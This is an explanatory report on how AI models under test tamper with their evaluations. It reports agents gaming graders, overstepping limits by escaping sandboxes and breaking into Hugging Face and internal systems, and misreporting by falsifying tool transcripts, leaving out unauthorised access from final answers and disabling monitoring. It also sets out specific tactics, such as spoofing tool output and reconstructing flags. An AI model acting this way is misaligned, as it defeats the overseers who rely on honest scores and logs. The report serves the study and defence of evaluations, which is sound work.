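# Protecting AI evaluations from tampering by the models under test

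## The parts of an AI evaluation and how a tested model can tamper with them

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Researchers use the scores to track progress, companies use them to choose which model to deploy, and government institutes run their own tests to inform decisions about real-world use. Many older tests consisted of questions, with the model's answers checked against a key. Many current ones are agent evaluations, in which the model gets a computer and a task to complete by running commands, editing files and reading the results.

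An evaluation runs on computers, often the same ones as the model it tests. The evaluation pipeline is everything between choosing a test and publishing its result: the tasks, the environment in which the model works, the scoring, the logs, the storage and the services that these share. The tested model is the model whose ability is being measured, together with any code it writes or leaves running. If the tested model can change the pipeline, its score may reflect only that change.

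### One coding test from start to finish

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a common scoring method. DeepSWE, for example, is a benchmark of long software-engineering jobs. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) follows one of its tasks, in which the model must extend a small scripting language so that requesting every second letter of "abcdef" returns "ace". The tests, which the model must not see, contain the value "ace". Expected answers, secret tests and scoring details of this kind are the task's hidden data.

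The evaluator, the organisation that runs the test, starts with the task files: the instructions, the source code of the programming language's interpreter and an image of the computer the model will work on. The model can read anything left in these files when they were packaged. One model copied reference solutions from a project's version history, which produces a false score for what looks like a neat repair by an expert.

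The next part is the sandbox, an isolated computer environment in which the model works. The *Sandboxing* page of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains that in Inspect, its evaluation software, the main evaluation process handles the model's tool calls, while shell commands and other code typically run inside the sandbox. A model can alter programs in the sandbox, and if the grader later relies on one of them, the false result looks like an ordinary run in which every test passed. Houlamy and colleagues describe such an attack on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, where the test set-up used a download utility that the agent had replaced.

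Coding work also needs outside services. The model fetches software libraries, sometimes through a package mirror, a server that keeps local copies of public packages. Benchmarks and their answers may be stored on hosting platforms such as Hugging Face, a public repository of AI models and test sets. A model can use these services to read answers or leave notes for later runs, and its false score then looks as if it solved the problems unaided. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal tests broke into Hugging Face.

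When the model stops, the harness (the program that passes its commands to the sandbox) collects the changed files as the submission. A model can include something in them that alters what the later check means, and the false score then looks like one earned by a valid solution submitted in the normal way. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes a run on a task in Lean, a language in which a computer checks mathematical proofs. The submitted files switched off part of the proof check, so the grader gave an invalid proof the full mark of 1.00 even though it rebuilt the project from scratch in an isolated environment. The isolation worked, but the rule on what a submission may contain did not exclude such files.

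The next step is to run the tests, which for most tasks means running the model's code. Although the model has finished working by then, its code can still overwrite the outcome of each test and make it look as though every test passed. Houlamy and colleagues address this with separated grading, a design that determines the result outside every environment the tested model's code can reach.

The grader, which may be a program, a second model or a person, turns the outcome into a score. In the slicing task, it is a program that compares the returned text with "ace". A model can replace the program or read an answer the program has already worked out. The resulting false score looks perfect, and is sometimes too good to be plausible.

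During the run, the harness writes a transcript, which logs the model's reasoning, its actions and what the tools returned. According to AISI, Inspect saves its logs by default in a subfolder of the current working directory. A model that escaped the sandbox and reached that folder could delete or rewrite entries, making the run behind a false score look legitimate.

Last, the evaluator stores the score, resets the machines and publishes the result. A model could alter the stored score or leave files that survive the reset, and the false score would look like a real improvement over earlier runs.

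### Cheating, tampering and what is neither

Evaluators define cheating differently. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses the word for going outside the defined scope of a task or taking an action that the rules explicitly prohibit. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, written by Hamin and Edelman for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), counts it as cheating when a model exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluator built it, even if the model breaks no rule. A longer write-up from NIST, CAISI's parent agency, adds that whether a model cheated depends on the evaluator's intent, not on what the model understood. METR, a research non-profit that tests advanced models, took a similar approach in 2025 when it instructed its automated monitor to rate from 0 to 10 how likely it was that an agent had exploited the scoring system or the environment in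 an unintended way.

The intent test catches loopholes that nobody thought to forbid. It also lets an evaluator decide afterwards what it intended, and a developer whose score is disallowed may fairly object. A workable compromise is to define cheating as reaching the goal of a test by a route that its rules or scope exclude. The evaluator should write the scope down beforehand.

Tampering is cheating that alters or intrudes on the evaluation pipeline itself. Zheng and colleagues describe a run in which an agent cheated without tampering. The task was to work out which telecom customer records belonged together. The agent found the task's public source repository, downloaded the answer labels and converted them into the required format, but it changed nothing in the pipeline. An honest run on the same task earned the same mark. CAISI's two categories of cheating do not follow this distinction.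 "Solution contamination" covers a model that installs a newer version of the code that already contains the fix. "Grader gaming" covers a model that writes special logic for the tests, which leaves the grader unchanged, but it could also cover a model that rewrites the grader, which is tampering.

The difference between plain cheating and tampering matters most after the run. Plain cheating leaves the transcript intact, so a reviewer can find the download and set the score to zero, but tampering can damage the evidence as well as the score.

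Some scores are wrong even though every part of the pipeline worked as designed. Many benchmarks are public, solutions included, so a developer may have trained the model on the answers, accidentally or deliberately. A sandbox can't stop a model from using answers it has already memorized.

A model may also underperform on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. The resulting score is too low, which is serious when the test measures dangerous abilities. METR (2025) looked for unprompted sandbagging while assembling MALT, a collection of 10,919 agent transcripts, and found none, so it prompted a model to produce examples. METR also warned that some forms of sandbagging probably leave no trace in a transcript.

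A model can also recognise the test and behave differently from how it would in ordinary use. It may even use that recognition to cheat. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) recounts Anthropic's finding that its model Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was facing and then searched for the answer key online. Anthropic documented two successful attempts and sixteen failures. Protecting the pipeline might have stopped the model from searching for the key, but not from recognising the benchmark.

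### A short history of gamed graders

Programs were exploiting flaws in how they were scored before anyone tested language models as agents. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects anecdotes from researchers who breed programs by selection. One concerns GenProg, which repairs software by giving more offspring to the variants that pass more tests. In some experiments, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched a set of target files. The top scorers were plainly broken, and one had deleted the target files. Selection kept whatever scored well, so this happened without any plan by GenProg. The researchers changed the scoring or disallowed the behaviour, and then got working repairs.

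People also attack graders. Automatic judges for programming competitions have long had to run strangers' code, and Houlamy and colleagues cite a survey of attacks on these judges that includes submissions designed to fill the disk.

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding high scores, has led language models to tamper with how they are scored, a problem known as reward hacking. In 2025 METR reported it in its evaluations of software and AI research skills. NIST quotes METR's researchers on models "modifying the tests or scoring code" and gaining access to the answers used to check their work. According to OpenAI's April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini, METR detected reward hacking in roughly 1% of o3's task attempts, but the rate varied a good deal by task. When asked to speed up an operation on a graphics chip, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring function in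 5 of 24 experiments, for example by interfering with the timing so that the recorded runtime was minimal. METR scored the successful hacks as zero. MALT, published in October 2025, contains 103 unprompted examples of models bypassing or ignoring a task's constraints, but METR had searched for suspicious runs and does not treat the count as a measure of frequency.

By 2026 the methods had become more elaborate. Rogero describes METR's June test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in which the model used its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had run on the same set-up. Although METR caught the cheating, it did not consider the results a robust measure of Sol's capabilities.

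### Who might tamper

The developer, the evaluator and the tested model can all reach the evaluation pipeline. The developer, the organisation that made the model, gains from a high score on a skills test and from a low score on a test for dangerous abilities. It could submit a specially tuned version or withhold bad runs. The evaluator could change results or publish only a selection of them. The developer and evaluator may be the same organisation, in which case no outsider is involved who could object. Auditors and laboratories have long dealt with people who had reasons to falsify a result.

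AI evaluations add a new potential source of tampering, the tested model itself. In a drug test, an athlete can swap a urine sample, but the sample cannot edit the laboratory's database. A model acts inside the system that is measuring it, and a test of coding or hacking requires much the same skills as tampering. The usual deterrents, such as bans and lawsuits, also have no obvious effect on a model.

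Published designs tend to guard against one party by trusting another. Houlamy and colleagues treat the agent as hostile and trust the benchmark's authors and the framework's own components. Zhao's *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) treats the agent and the team that runs it as a single audited party and relies on records that someone else writes. A score that outsiders have to take on trust needs protection against both the agent and the team that runs it.

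### What an evaluation has to keep intact

The model named in an evaluation report must be the one that was tested. A mismatch can occur without any ill will. METR examined checkpoints of o3 and o4-mini saved before the final versions, and readers would have attributed the findings to the wrong versions if OpenAI had not disclosed this. As Zhao recommends for deployed agents, the record of a test run should identify the model, its tools and its controls, so that a checker can match them against the documentation.

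An evaluation must keep its hidden data secret and prevent anyone from forging the verdict. Zheng and colleagues extend the second requirement to accidents, so that a crash, a time-out or garbled output never counts as a pass. Houlamy and colleagues found a DeepSWE task whose original grader counted crashed tests as passed. A pipeline that meets all these conditions can still accept work that doesn't achieve the task's purpose, but that is a fault in the test that better security will not fix.

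The log needs three properties. It is truthful if each entry matched events when the harness wrote it, it has integrity if no entry has changed since, and it is complete if nothing is missing. Any one of these can fail while the other two hold.

- **Truthfulness.** Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, made a harness add to its own record a sentence that the model had never produced. The harness also sealed the record with a hash chain, in which each entry carries a digital fingerprint of the one before. The seal checked out every time, because nobody had touched the record after the false sentence went in.
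- **Integrity.** Suppose the slicing test fails and the harness writes "failed". That evening someone changes the word to "passed". The entry was true when written, and every event still has its line.
- **Completeness.** In a case that Zhao constructed for teaching, an agent's signed log lists three emails with attachments, and the signatures are valid. The mail gateway shows four from the same account. If the agent sent the fourth, the log is incomplete, although every line in it is accurate and unaltered.

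Logs can omit events even when no one tampers with them. Dai and colleagues ran an unmodified copy of SWE-agent, a widely used harness, and in 19 of 28 runs in one set, the saved records lacked tool calls the model had made. The harness had rejected certain replies and recorded neither the replies nor the rejections. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a system for sealing agent logs, explicitly lists completeness as a non-goal, because the system protects the events that reach the recorder but cannot guarantee that all of them do.

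Older fields supply three terms for the safeguards. A tamper-evident record is designed to let people detect interference afterwards, even if they could not prevent it. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) states that such a record should expose gaps, among other things. Exposing a gap is feasible when someone removes an entry later, but much harder when nobody recorded the event.

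A chain of custody is an unbroken record of who held an item, when, and what they did to it. Anti-doping laboratories keep one for samples, and an evaluator could keep one for task files, submissions and logs.

Accreditation is formal recognition by an outside body that a laboratory is competent and follows a standard. Forensic laboratories have long experience with it. It covers the organisation and its methods, not each result, so an accredited laboratory can still issue a false result.

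## Investigations of agents that attacked their own tests in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident, which it summarised in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) the same day. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, wrote it after six days on OpenAI's premises.

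The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. Each task gives the agent a target program with a known flaw, and the agent must turn that flaw into a working attack. The agent proves it succeeded by retrieving a "flag", a piece of secret data on the target machine. The instructions made clear that only the specified flaw counted and that any other method would fail.

OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, without internet access. But the agents could install software through Artifactory, a package server that OpenAI ran for its research systems. All the agents shared this server, and it could reach the internet. About 95% of the agents in the later attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is also a public product.

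### Warnings from May to July

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What OpenAI saw or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 to 26 May | During training runs, agents left notes for one another on Artifactory, then used it to reach the internet. | In late May an internal team noticed an agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access. |
| 26 and 27 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over Artifactory and scanned the research network. | The scan set off an alert. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and to the message board, but on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. |
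| 4 to 7 July | Heavy agent traffic knocked Artifactory out. | Responders found an unauthorised administrator account and rebuilt the server, which cleared the board. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. |
| 8 to 13 July | Agents reached the internet again, set up a new board and, from 11 July, broke into Hugging Face. | OpenAI noticed none of this at the time. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July. |
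| 16 and 17 July | | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion. OpenAI got in touch as a customer, to find out whether its own data was affected. |
| 19 to 21 July | Agents took control of a cluster of OpenAI's research computers. | An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to stop the tests. It linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. |

OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble on three occasions before the intrusion, but not all of them knew what the others had seen. The June responders had identified the message board, but according to OpenAI, the leaders who dealt with the July outage were unaware of it or of what it meant. Their repairs removed the shared password and blocked the route to administrator rights that the agents had used in June. The agents found a different flaw, and one of them opened an outside web page at 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

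Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reported that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The company largely agrees, writing in the technical report that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response and in the summary that they "should have".

All three alarms concerned security, and OpenAI handled them that way, but they were also relevant to the test results. An agent that gets help from other agents is not showing what it can do alone, so an evaluator who learns of a shared message board should treat the scores from those runs as suspect, whatever happens to the server. The June alert already contained enough information to do this.

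OpenAI's main remedy is automated monitoring of the models' written reasoning. It had such monitors but did not run them on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but OpenAI had already used hindsight to make its monitors better at spotting exactly this behaviour, so a new kind of attack would be a harder test. Agents can also tamper with the monitors. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks and that one of them then denied it (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

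### Why the agents went after the grader

After the restart, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, many of which ran for several days. About 1,200 of them used the new message board, and by 13 July they had posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

An agent started the board because it was stuck on its task. After hours of work, it had concluded that the task was impossible because the rest of the program discarded the faulty code's output, so the flaw could never reveal the flag. It posted a request for ideas. Other agents, many of them also stuck, found the request while looking for ways to misuse the package server.

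Nobody designed these tasks to be impossible, but it is often hard to tell whether a flaw in a program is serious enough to build an attack on. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its targets cannot be attacked in the specified way. OpenAI counted 198 tasks, 22% of the total, that none of its models had ever solved. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% came from those 198. If that figure counts each task once, the agents discussed at most about 15 of the 700 tasks that some model had solved. Some of the 198 may be solvable, but the agents on the board were overwhelmingly those with no known honest way to pass.

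OpenAI also gave its agents different allowances for how much they could reason, some far larger than any customer gets, and the agents with larger allowances were more likely to join the board. OpenAI attributes this to persistence, saying that its models rarely gave up and strayed further from the rules the longer they worked. Another possible explanation is that an agent running for days has more chances to come across the board. The published figures do not separate the two explanations.

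Within hours, the agents on the board could work out the flag for any task, because they had reconstructed the formula ExploitGym uses to generate flags from the benchmark's public paper and code. They could have submitted the flags immediately but held back because the paper describes a second check, on whether the solver used the intended flaw, and they assumed a grader would check this by reading their transcripts. An agent that had seen its flag improperly called itself "poisoned", because its transcript would reveal this.

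OpenAI had not built that second check. Its grader only compared flags, so a reconstructed flag would have received full marks. OpenAI concedes that the campaign did not improve the score.

Much of the agents' work over the next days was an attempt to fool a grader that did not exist. This led to the attack on Hugging Face, where the agents hoped to find private files showing how the scoring worked. METR had a model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and label the motives in their written reasoning. The model labeled 97 agents as interested in the grader's code or in access to the grader, and 89 as looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts (one agent could have several motives). When the model had to pick one main motive for each agent, it chose the grader for about 60% and solutions or earlier records for about 30%. METR did not have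 time to check these labels carefully.

OpenAI's technical report differs in emphasis, describing agents that mainly "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". If the agents were after answers, better protection of the answer key might have kept them away from Hugging Face. If they were after the grader, as METR suggests, that protection would not have been enough, because most of them already had the answer. METR's reading fits the sequence of events better, since the agents had their flags two days before they found a way into Hugging Face.

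The rule was announced but not enforced. The threat of a check pushed the agents towards tampering with their transcripts, and because there was no check, a reconstructed flag would have counted as a successful attack. A real check would have been better, but a grader that reads transcripts is only as reliable as the transcripts, and the agents had already begun tampering with them.

### What the agents attacked and what worked

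**Test targets.** Agents tried to make impossible tasks solvable by replacing the target with an easier one. They built altered versions of many target programs in which the specified flaw did lead to the flag, and stored altered copies on the package server under a trusted name. A test machine still had to fetch an altered copy, and OpenAI found no evidence that any of its machines had fetched or run one. Some agents tried to crash their own target in the hope that the system would replace it with the altered copy, though they would almost certainly fail their task if this didn't work. Others recruited help for these experiments from agents that had little of their allowance left, and sometimes put considerable pressure on them.

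An agent's run ends when it submits its work, so it cannot normally watch the grader. Agents tried to get around this by leaving small programs running that would report to the message board when something read the flag file, so that other agents could learn from the finished run. One program sent back the beginning of the command that starts the grader, but most of the others failed or went off by accident. According to METR, the agents had found no general way to trick the grader by 13 July, although submitting the reconstructed flag would have worked all along.

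At least a fifth of the agents that METR studied showed a clear interest in altering their own transcripts, and a looser count put the share nearer half. Some managed to falsify new entries. On 9 July an agent got false text added before a command's real output. By 11 July others could suppress the real output altogether, and then make the transcript show one command while the machine ran another. Agents also tried to remove old entries, which was what the "poisoned" agents most needed to do, but METR found no case in which this succeeded. Several agents deleted or edited log files inside their own sandbox, but this did not change the transcripts METR read, because OpenAI recorded those separately.

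The agents repeatedly succeeded in attacking shared services and hosting platforms. They ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, took administrator-level control of parts of its systems and downloaded four private code repositories. They launched the attack from a test environment that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open. On 13 July they regained administrator rights over Artifactory. They learned nothing from any of this about how to beat the grader, and their interest in Hugging Face faded partly for that reason.

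The defences closest to the score mostly held, while the services around the test were compromised. This is somewhat reassuring for anyone who has to rely on the results, but METR did not look carefully at what the agents finally submitted. Many of the runs stopped abruptly early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, so these agents probably never submitted anything. Neither investigation gives a count of the agents that submitted a reconstructed flag and passed, so little is publicly known about how many ExploitGym scores were false.

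### The follow-up of 10 November

On 10 November OpenAI published more about the last day of the incident. The Chinese news portal Phoenix carried two accounts of it. According to the first, 凤凰网's *AI作弊不稀奇，它还懂“抗拒从严，回家过年”* (2026), five agents in the tests of 19 July gained the highest privileges in OpenAI's internal system for building and testing software. Some repaired test targets that had stopped responding, some changed the test's settings, and some read logs and grading code that they should not have been able to see. One switched off a security feature that makes attacks harder, on the grounds that this restored the environment to its correct state.

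This brought agents closer to the scoring system than anything METR had documented. In July's earlier runs the agents had guessed at how the grader worked, but now some had its code. They had also altered the conditions of the test, so a flag captured afterwards is weak evidence of the agent's skill. There is a similar problem with the timeline in OpenAI's August report, which lists a flag captured at 17:34 on 19 July as a solution of the intended challenge. About half an hour earlier, an agent in the same test environment had replaced the connection points of a live challenge with ones it controlled.

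The five agents had help from earlier runs. The second account, 凤凰网's *“别提越权”，OpenAI自曝* (2026), describes messages, code and passwords that other agents had left on Artifactory. These included a job request that the system had rejected but whose instructions a later agent could still reuse. Ten agents also tried old passwords on Hugging Face, but all their attempts to reach protected material failed.

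Agents cooperated less this time. The two rounds of tests involved 17,960 agents, of which 79 read notes from other runs. OpenAI confirmed only two extended conversations between agents, both within the same round. Resetting each agent's sandbox and breaking up the large group from early July were not enough, because a single agent could still get in using what others had left behind.

An agent's final answer is poor evidence of how it got its result. Two of the five agents did not mention in their final answers what they had done. One of them had reasoned that the task required only the flag and that it should avoid mentioning the unauthorised access. Another agent considered deleting records that might trouble a human reviewer, and OpenAI could not establish whether it did. One agent admitted in its final answer that it had gone beyond its target, but it had known this for some time and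 carried on.

The first Phoenix account also describes two smaller cases at OpenAI. On 27 March, a research model taking a programming test obtained the inputs of 636 hidden tests and searched for the expected outputs. During the search it ran commands on an internal machine for chip design, but it did not find the outputs. On 3 July, a model had to prepare two spreadsheets that other models would mark. It renamed the files to include what looked like a teacher's note asking for full marks. Two of the three graders complied, whereas hundreds of agents spent days on ExploitGym's grader without gaining a point. OpenAI noticed the renamed files because the scores were unusually high.

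### How far the surviving records can be trusted

METR's account is based almost entirely on a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which include the agents' written reasoning. METR openly acknowledges gaps in both.

METR's record of the agents' activity is incomplete. An agent's container (its separate working environment on a shared machine) sometimes reset to an earlier state, which erased the record of what the agent had just done. METR estimates that these resets removed 3% to 4% of the agents' activity after they had found the board. An unknown share of transcripts also stop too early. To see how much was missing, METR picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace who wrote them. It found the exact action behind 93 of them and a likely author for six more. METR has a little over 90% of the activity on the board between 7 and 13 July, but it saw only one transcript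 from before the server was rebuilt on 6 July.

The first sets of transcripts were much less complete. OpenAI had selected them by searching for signs of the intrusion, and when METR tried to trace 15 messages about Hugging Face, it could match only three to their authors. A larger check by OpenAI put the coverage at roughly 30%. After METR pointed this out, OpenAI invited the team back for a third visit with a far more complete set. METR discovered only during that visit that agents had falsified tool records. It would have missed this, the most important finding about the transcripts, if the work had ended after the two days originally planned.

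The transcripts carried no times for individual actions. METR rebuilt them from moments when an agent got the time, for example by querying its computer, and estimated the rest by assuming a steady pace between those moments. When METR hid a known time and estimated it from its neighbours, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes. Errors were larger where known times were rare, and the worst was about nine hours. The order of events over a day is therefore reliable, but claims that one agent acted a few minutes before another are weaker.

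OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a week after agents had regained administrator rights over its server, which would have let them delete or rewrite messages. METR found agents that tried to do this but none that succeeded, and it points out that they had little reason to. The board is probably intact, but nobody can prove it because METR had no transcripts from 19 July, when agents had even wider access.

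The last problem is that METR relied on a model involved in the attack to analyze it. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so METR gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part. These agents made ordinary mistakes: one overlooked a large amount of data, and another made up differences between two datasets. They also tended to side with the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-looking description, and the summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR did not catch Sol lying, but doubts that it would have noticed if Sol had. The practical alternative was to read very little of the transcripts. METR's numbers are still most trustworthy where a simple text search or a hand check supports them, and least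 trustworthy where they depend on a model's view of another model's intentions.

### Did the agents falsify the logs?

The two August reports appear to contradict each other about falsified tool records. METR found clear evidence of them in at least 96 of its transcripts, or about 7%. OpenAI acknowledges that models tried to manipulate the record of their tool use, but says that none of the attempts it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see".

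In one of METR's examples, the transcript shows a command that should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST". The agent had earlier set up a program that intercepted the command and returned the false output without running it. The logging system recorded that output exactly as it received it.

The log was therefore not a truthful record, but its integrity was intact, since METR found no successful changes to any earlier entries. If OpenAI meant that no agent had edited its stored logs, both statements can be true.

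That is probably the largest part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it if "affected" has its normal meaning, because a false output that ends up in a transcript has affected that transcript.

OpenAI may have meant different records, since METR could only guess that a grader would have used transcripts like the ones METR was given. Or the statement may be true because ExploitGym's grader read no transcripts and the monitors were not running, which would be less reassuring. OpenAI probably knew of METR's finding, because METR sent it a draft containing the finding on 19 August and OpenAI returned comments twice before publication. METR did not see OpenAI's report in advance, so it could not query the statement. OpenAI could settle the matter by saying which logs it meant.

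The falsified entries that METR found were small and obvious tests. METR saw no agent use the method to fake a convincing solution, but it notes that a more skilful forgery would be harder to spot. The steps an agent took to set up the forgery stayed visible in its transcript, so a careful reviewer can find the point after which the tool records are unreliable. The agents also did not alter their written reasoning, where many described exactly what they were doing. Sealing the log would not have helped, just as it did not help in Dai and colleagues' experiment.

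### The terms of the outside investigation

OpenAI set the period that METR could examine, and the two agreed on seven questions. These covered what the agents did, how they reasoned, whether they worked together and whether they hid their actions. They did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how it had investigated or whether its planned repairs were adequate. Information about the missed warnings of May and June, where OpenAI has the most to lose, therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI itself.

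OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's text. It withheld the exact number of agents, the size of their allowances, details of the container resets and some facts about how it had trained the main model. It allowed 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in METR's private version. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where noted in the text. METR took no payment, but used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.

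METR also admits that a concern outside any contract influenced some of its decisions about drafting and redactions. It wants companies to keep inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and it knew that a harsh report might discourage them. It stands by its findings. METR praises OpenAI's openness and regards the exercise as a strong precedent. The third visit partly justifies that praise, because OpenAI handed over the data that exposed the falsified records when it could have let the weaker report stand.

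OpenAI's own report drew harsher criticism. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) objected that it included essentially none of the models' reasoning in their own words and nothing about what OpenAI's staff had been thinking. The first complaint applies less to OpenAI's summary, which quotes the agents several times. The second is harder to answer, because nobody outside the company can tell why on-call staff thought it was safe to let the June run continue.

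### Other incidents and the problem of counting

AISI has also had two incidents. In one, a model tried to reach AISI's infrastructure during a test that AISI had misconfigured. In the other, AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs between 25 and 28 July. These cases are far smaller than OpenAI's, but they show that the problem is not limited to one company's test environment. METR notes, citing an AISI incident report, that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards.

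Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, and assessed them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The models attacked what they took to be their targets and did not tamper with the grading, so the incidents are evidence of failed containment more than of unreliable scores. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* describes the disclosures by Anthropic and Meta as following from OpenAI's. The cluster of reports in the summer of 2026 may therefore reflect companies starting to look for such incidents, or to disclose them, rather than a sudden rise in bad behaviour.

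AISI's 10 runs out of 122 (about 8%) cannot be directly compared with the five agents out of 17,960 (about 0.03%) that had top privileges on 19 July, because the two figures count very different things. The second would be much larger if it included every agent that broke a rule. METR's 7% has a narrower base than it seems, because nearly all its transcripts came from agents that had already found the message board. OpenAI removed the total number of agents from METR's report, so no one outside can work out a rate for the main incident. The tests also ran without the safeguards that customers get, and OpenAI measured far less of this behaviour with those safeguards in place.

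Investigations of this kind are useful for showing that a behavior is possible and how it happens. Before July 2026, an evaluator could reasonably have doubted that tested models would rewrite their own tool records or swap the programs they were supposed to attack. METR's transcripts show agents rewriting their tool records and coming within a step of swapping the programs. They also show which barriers held, such as transcripts recorded outside the agents' reach, and which did not, such as a shared package server.

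These cases don't show how often agents attack their tests, because they came to light only when a server crashed, a security tool raised an alert, or a score looked too high. An agent that submitted a reconstructed flag and received an ordinary pass would have caused none of these. Finding out how common such passes are requires searching runs that seemed normal.

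## How often models break test rules, from log reviews and prompt trials

Several organisations have searched ordinary test logs for cheating. Three of these reviews covered the same benchmark, Cybench, and found cheating in 0.3%, 3.4% and 37.1% of the cases they looked at. Cybench consists of puzzles from human hacking competitions. An agent solves one by breaking into a program or decoding a file and submitting the flag inside. Competitors often publish their solutions, so an agent with internet access may be able to look up the answer.

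### What the reviews counted

CAISI searched logs it had collected for other purposes. According to CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), several AI reviewers read each transcript along with the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark. Each reviewer gave a confidence score from 1 to 10. CAISI counted detections that averaged at least 5, and people then checked every successful case.

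Hamin and Edelman found successful cheating in 0.3% of the Cybench logs. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, 0.1% of logs contained a solution taken from a newer version of the code, and 0.2% contained one that passed the tests without properly fixing the bug. The rate was 4.8% on CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, where the agent must exploit a particular flaw in a server, because some agents instead overloaded the server until it crashed. Hamin and Edelman describe these figures as lower bounds. The logs came from models from 2025 and earlier, and only o3 and GPT-5 had found Cybench answers online.

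The Meerkat study (Stein, Brown and colleagues, April 2026) searched for cheating on several benchmarks. According to *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), it found cheating in 16 of 464 successful Cybench runs (3.4%), all by four models. These models had searched for public write-ups or overwritten tests.

Kouremetis and colleagues at the security company Dreadnode gave 23 Cybench tasks of medium difficulty to 22 models from seven developers, under three sets of instructions. They left out 23 of the 1,518 runs because the model had mostly stopped without doing anything. When the instructions did not mention cheating, the models passed 210 of 506 runs, and 78 of those passes (37.1%) involved cheating. Including failed runs, models tried to cheat 33.0% of the time. The only model that never tried was an older one from DeepSeek, which also passed none of the tasks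 under these instructions.

AISI's review, published in July 2026, covered its own hacking tests. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that AISI ran each of five models 475 times. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, which took the rates from AISI's charts, GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. If the runs were independent, each rate would have a margin of error of two to three percentage points. The gap between the highest and lowest rates is therefore probably real, but models with similar rates could easily rank differently in another set of runs.

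The AISI figures are for attempted cheating. AISI reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that its staff also read transcripts by hand before it publishes any capability result, and that to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has affected those results.

### Why the estimates run from 0.3% to 37%

| Review | Test | What it counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamin and Edelman | Cybench | Successful cheating, as a share of all runs | 0.3% |
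| Hamin and Edelman | CVE-Bench (internal version) | Successful cheating, as a share of all runs | 4.8% |
| Meerkat | Cybench | Passes that involved cheating, as a share of passes | 3.4% |
| AISI | Its own hacking tests | Attempts, as a share of all runs | 7.8% to 14.1% |
| Kouremetis and colleagues | 23 Cybench tasks, no rule against cheating | Attempts, as a share of all runs | 33.0% |
| Kouremetis and colleagues | The same runs | Passes that involved cheating, as a share of passes | 37.1% |

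Dreadnode's and CAISI's rates differ partly because they have different denominators. Dreadnode's 78 cheated passes are 37.1% of passes but only 15.4% of runs, and CAISI's 0.3% is a share of runs. As a share of runs, Dreadnode's rate is still about fifty times CAISI's on the same benchmark.

Internet access probably explains much of the difference. The agents in CAISI's logs had to fetch web pages with general programming tools, whereas Dreadnode gave its agents a search tool and, in the baseline runs, no rule against using it. Many of those searches were not cheating if cheating means taking a route that the rules or scope exclude. They still undermine the score as a measure of hacking skill, so they meet CAISI's definition.

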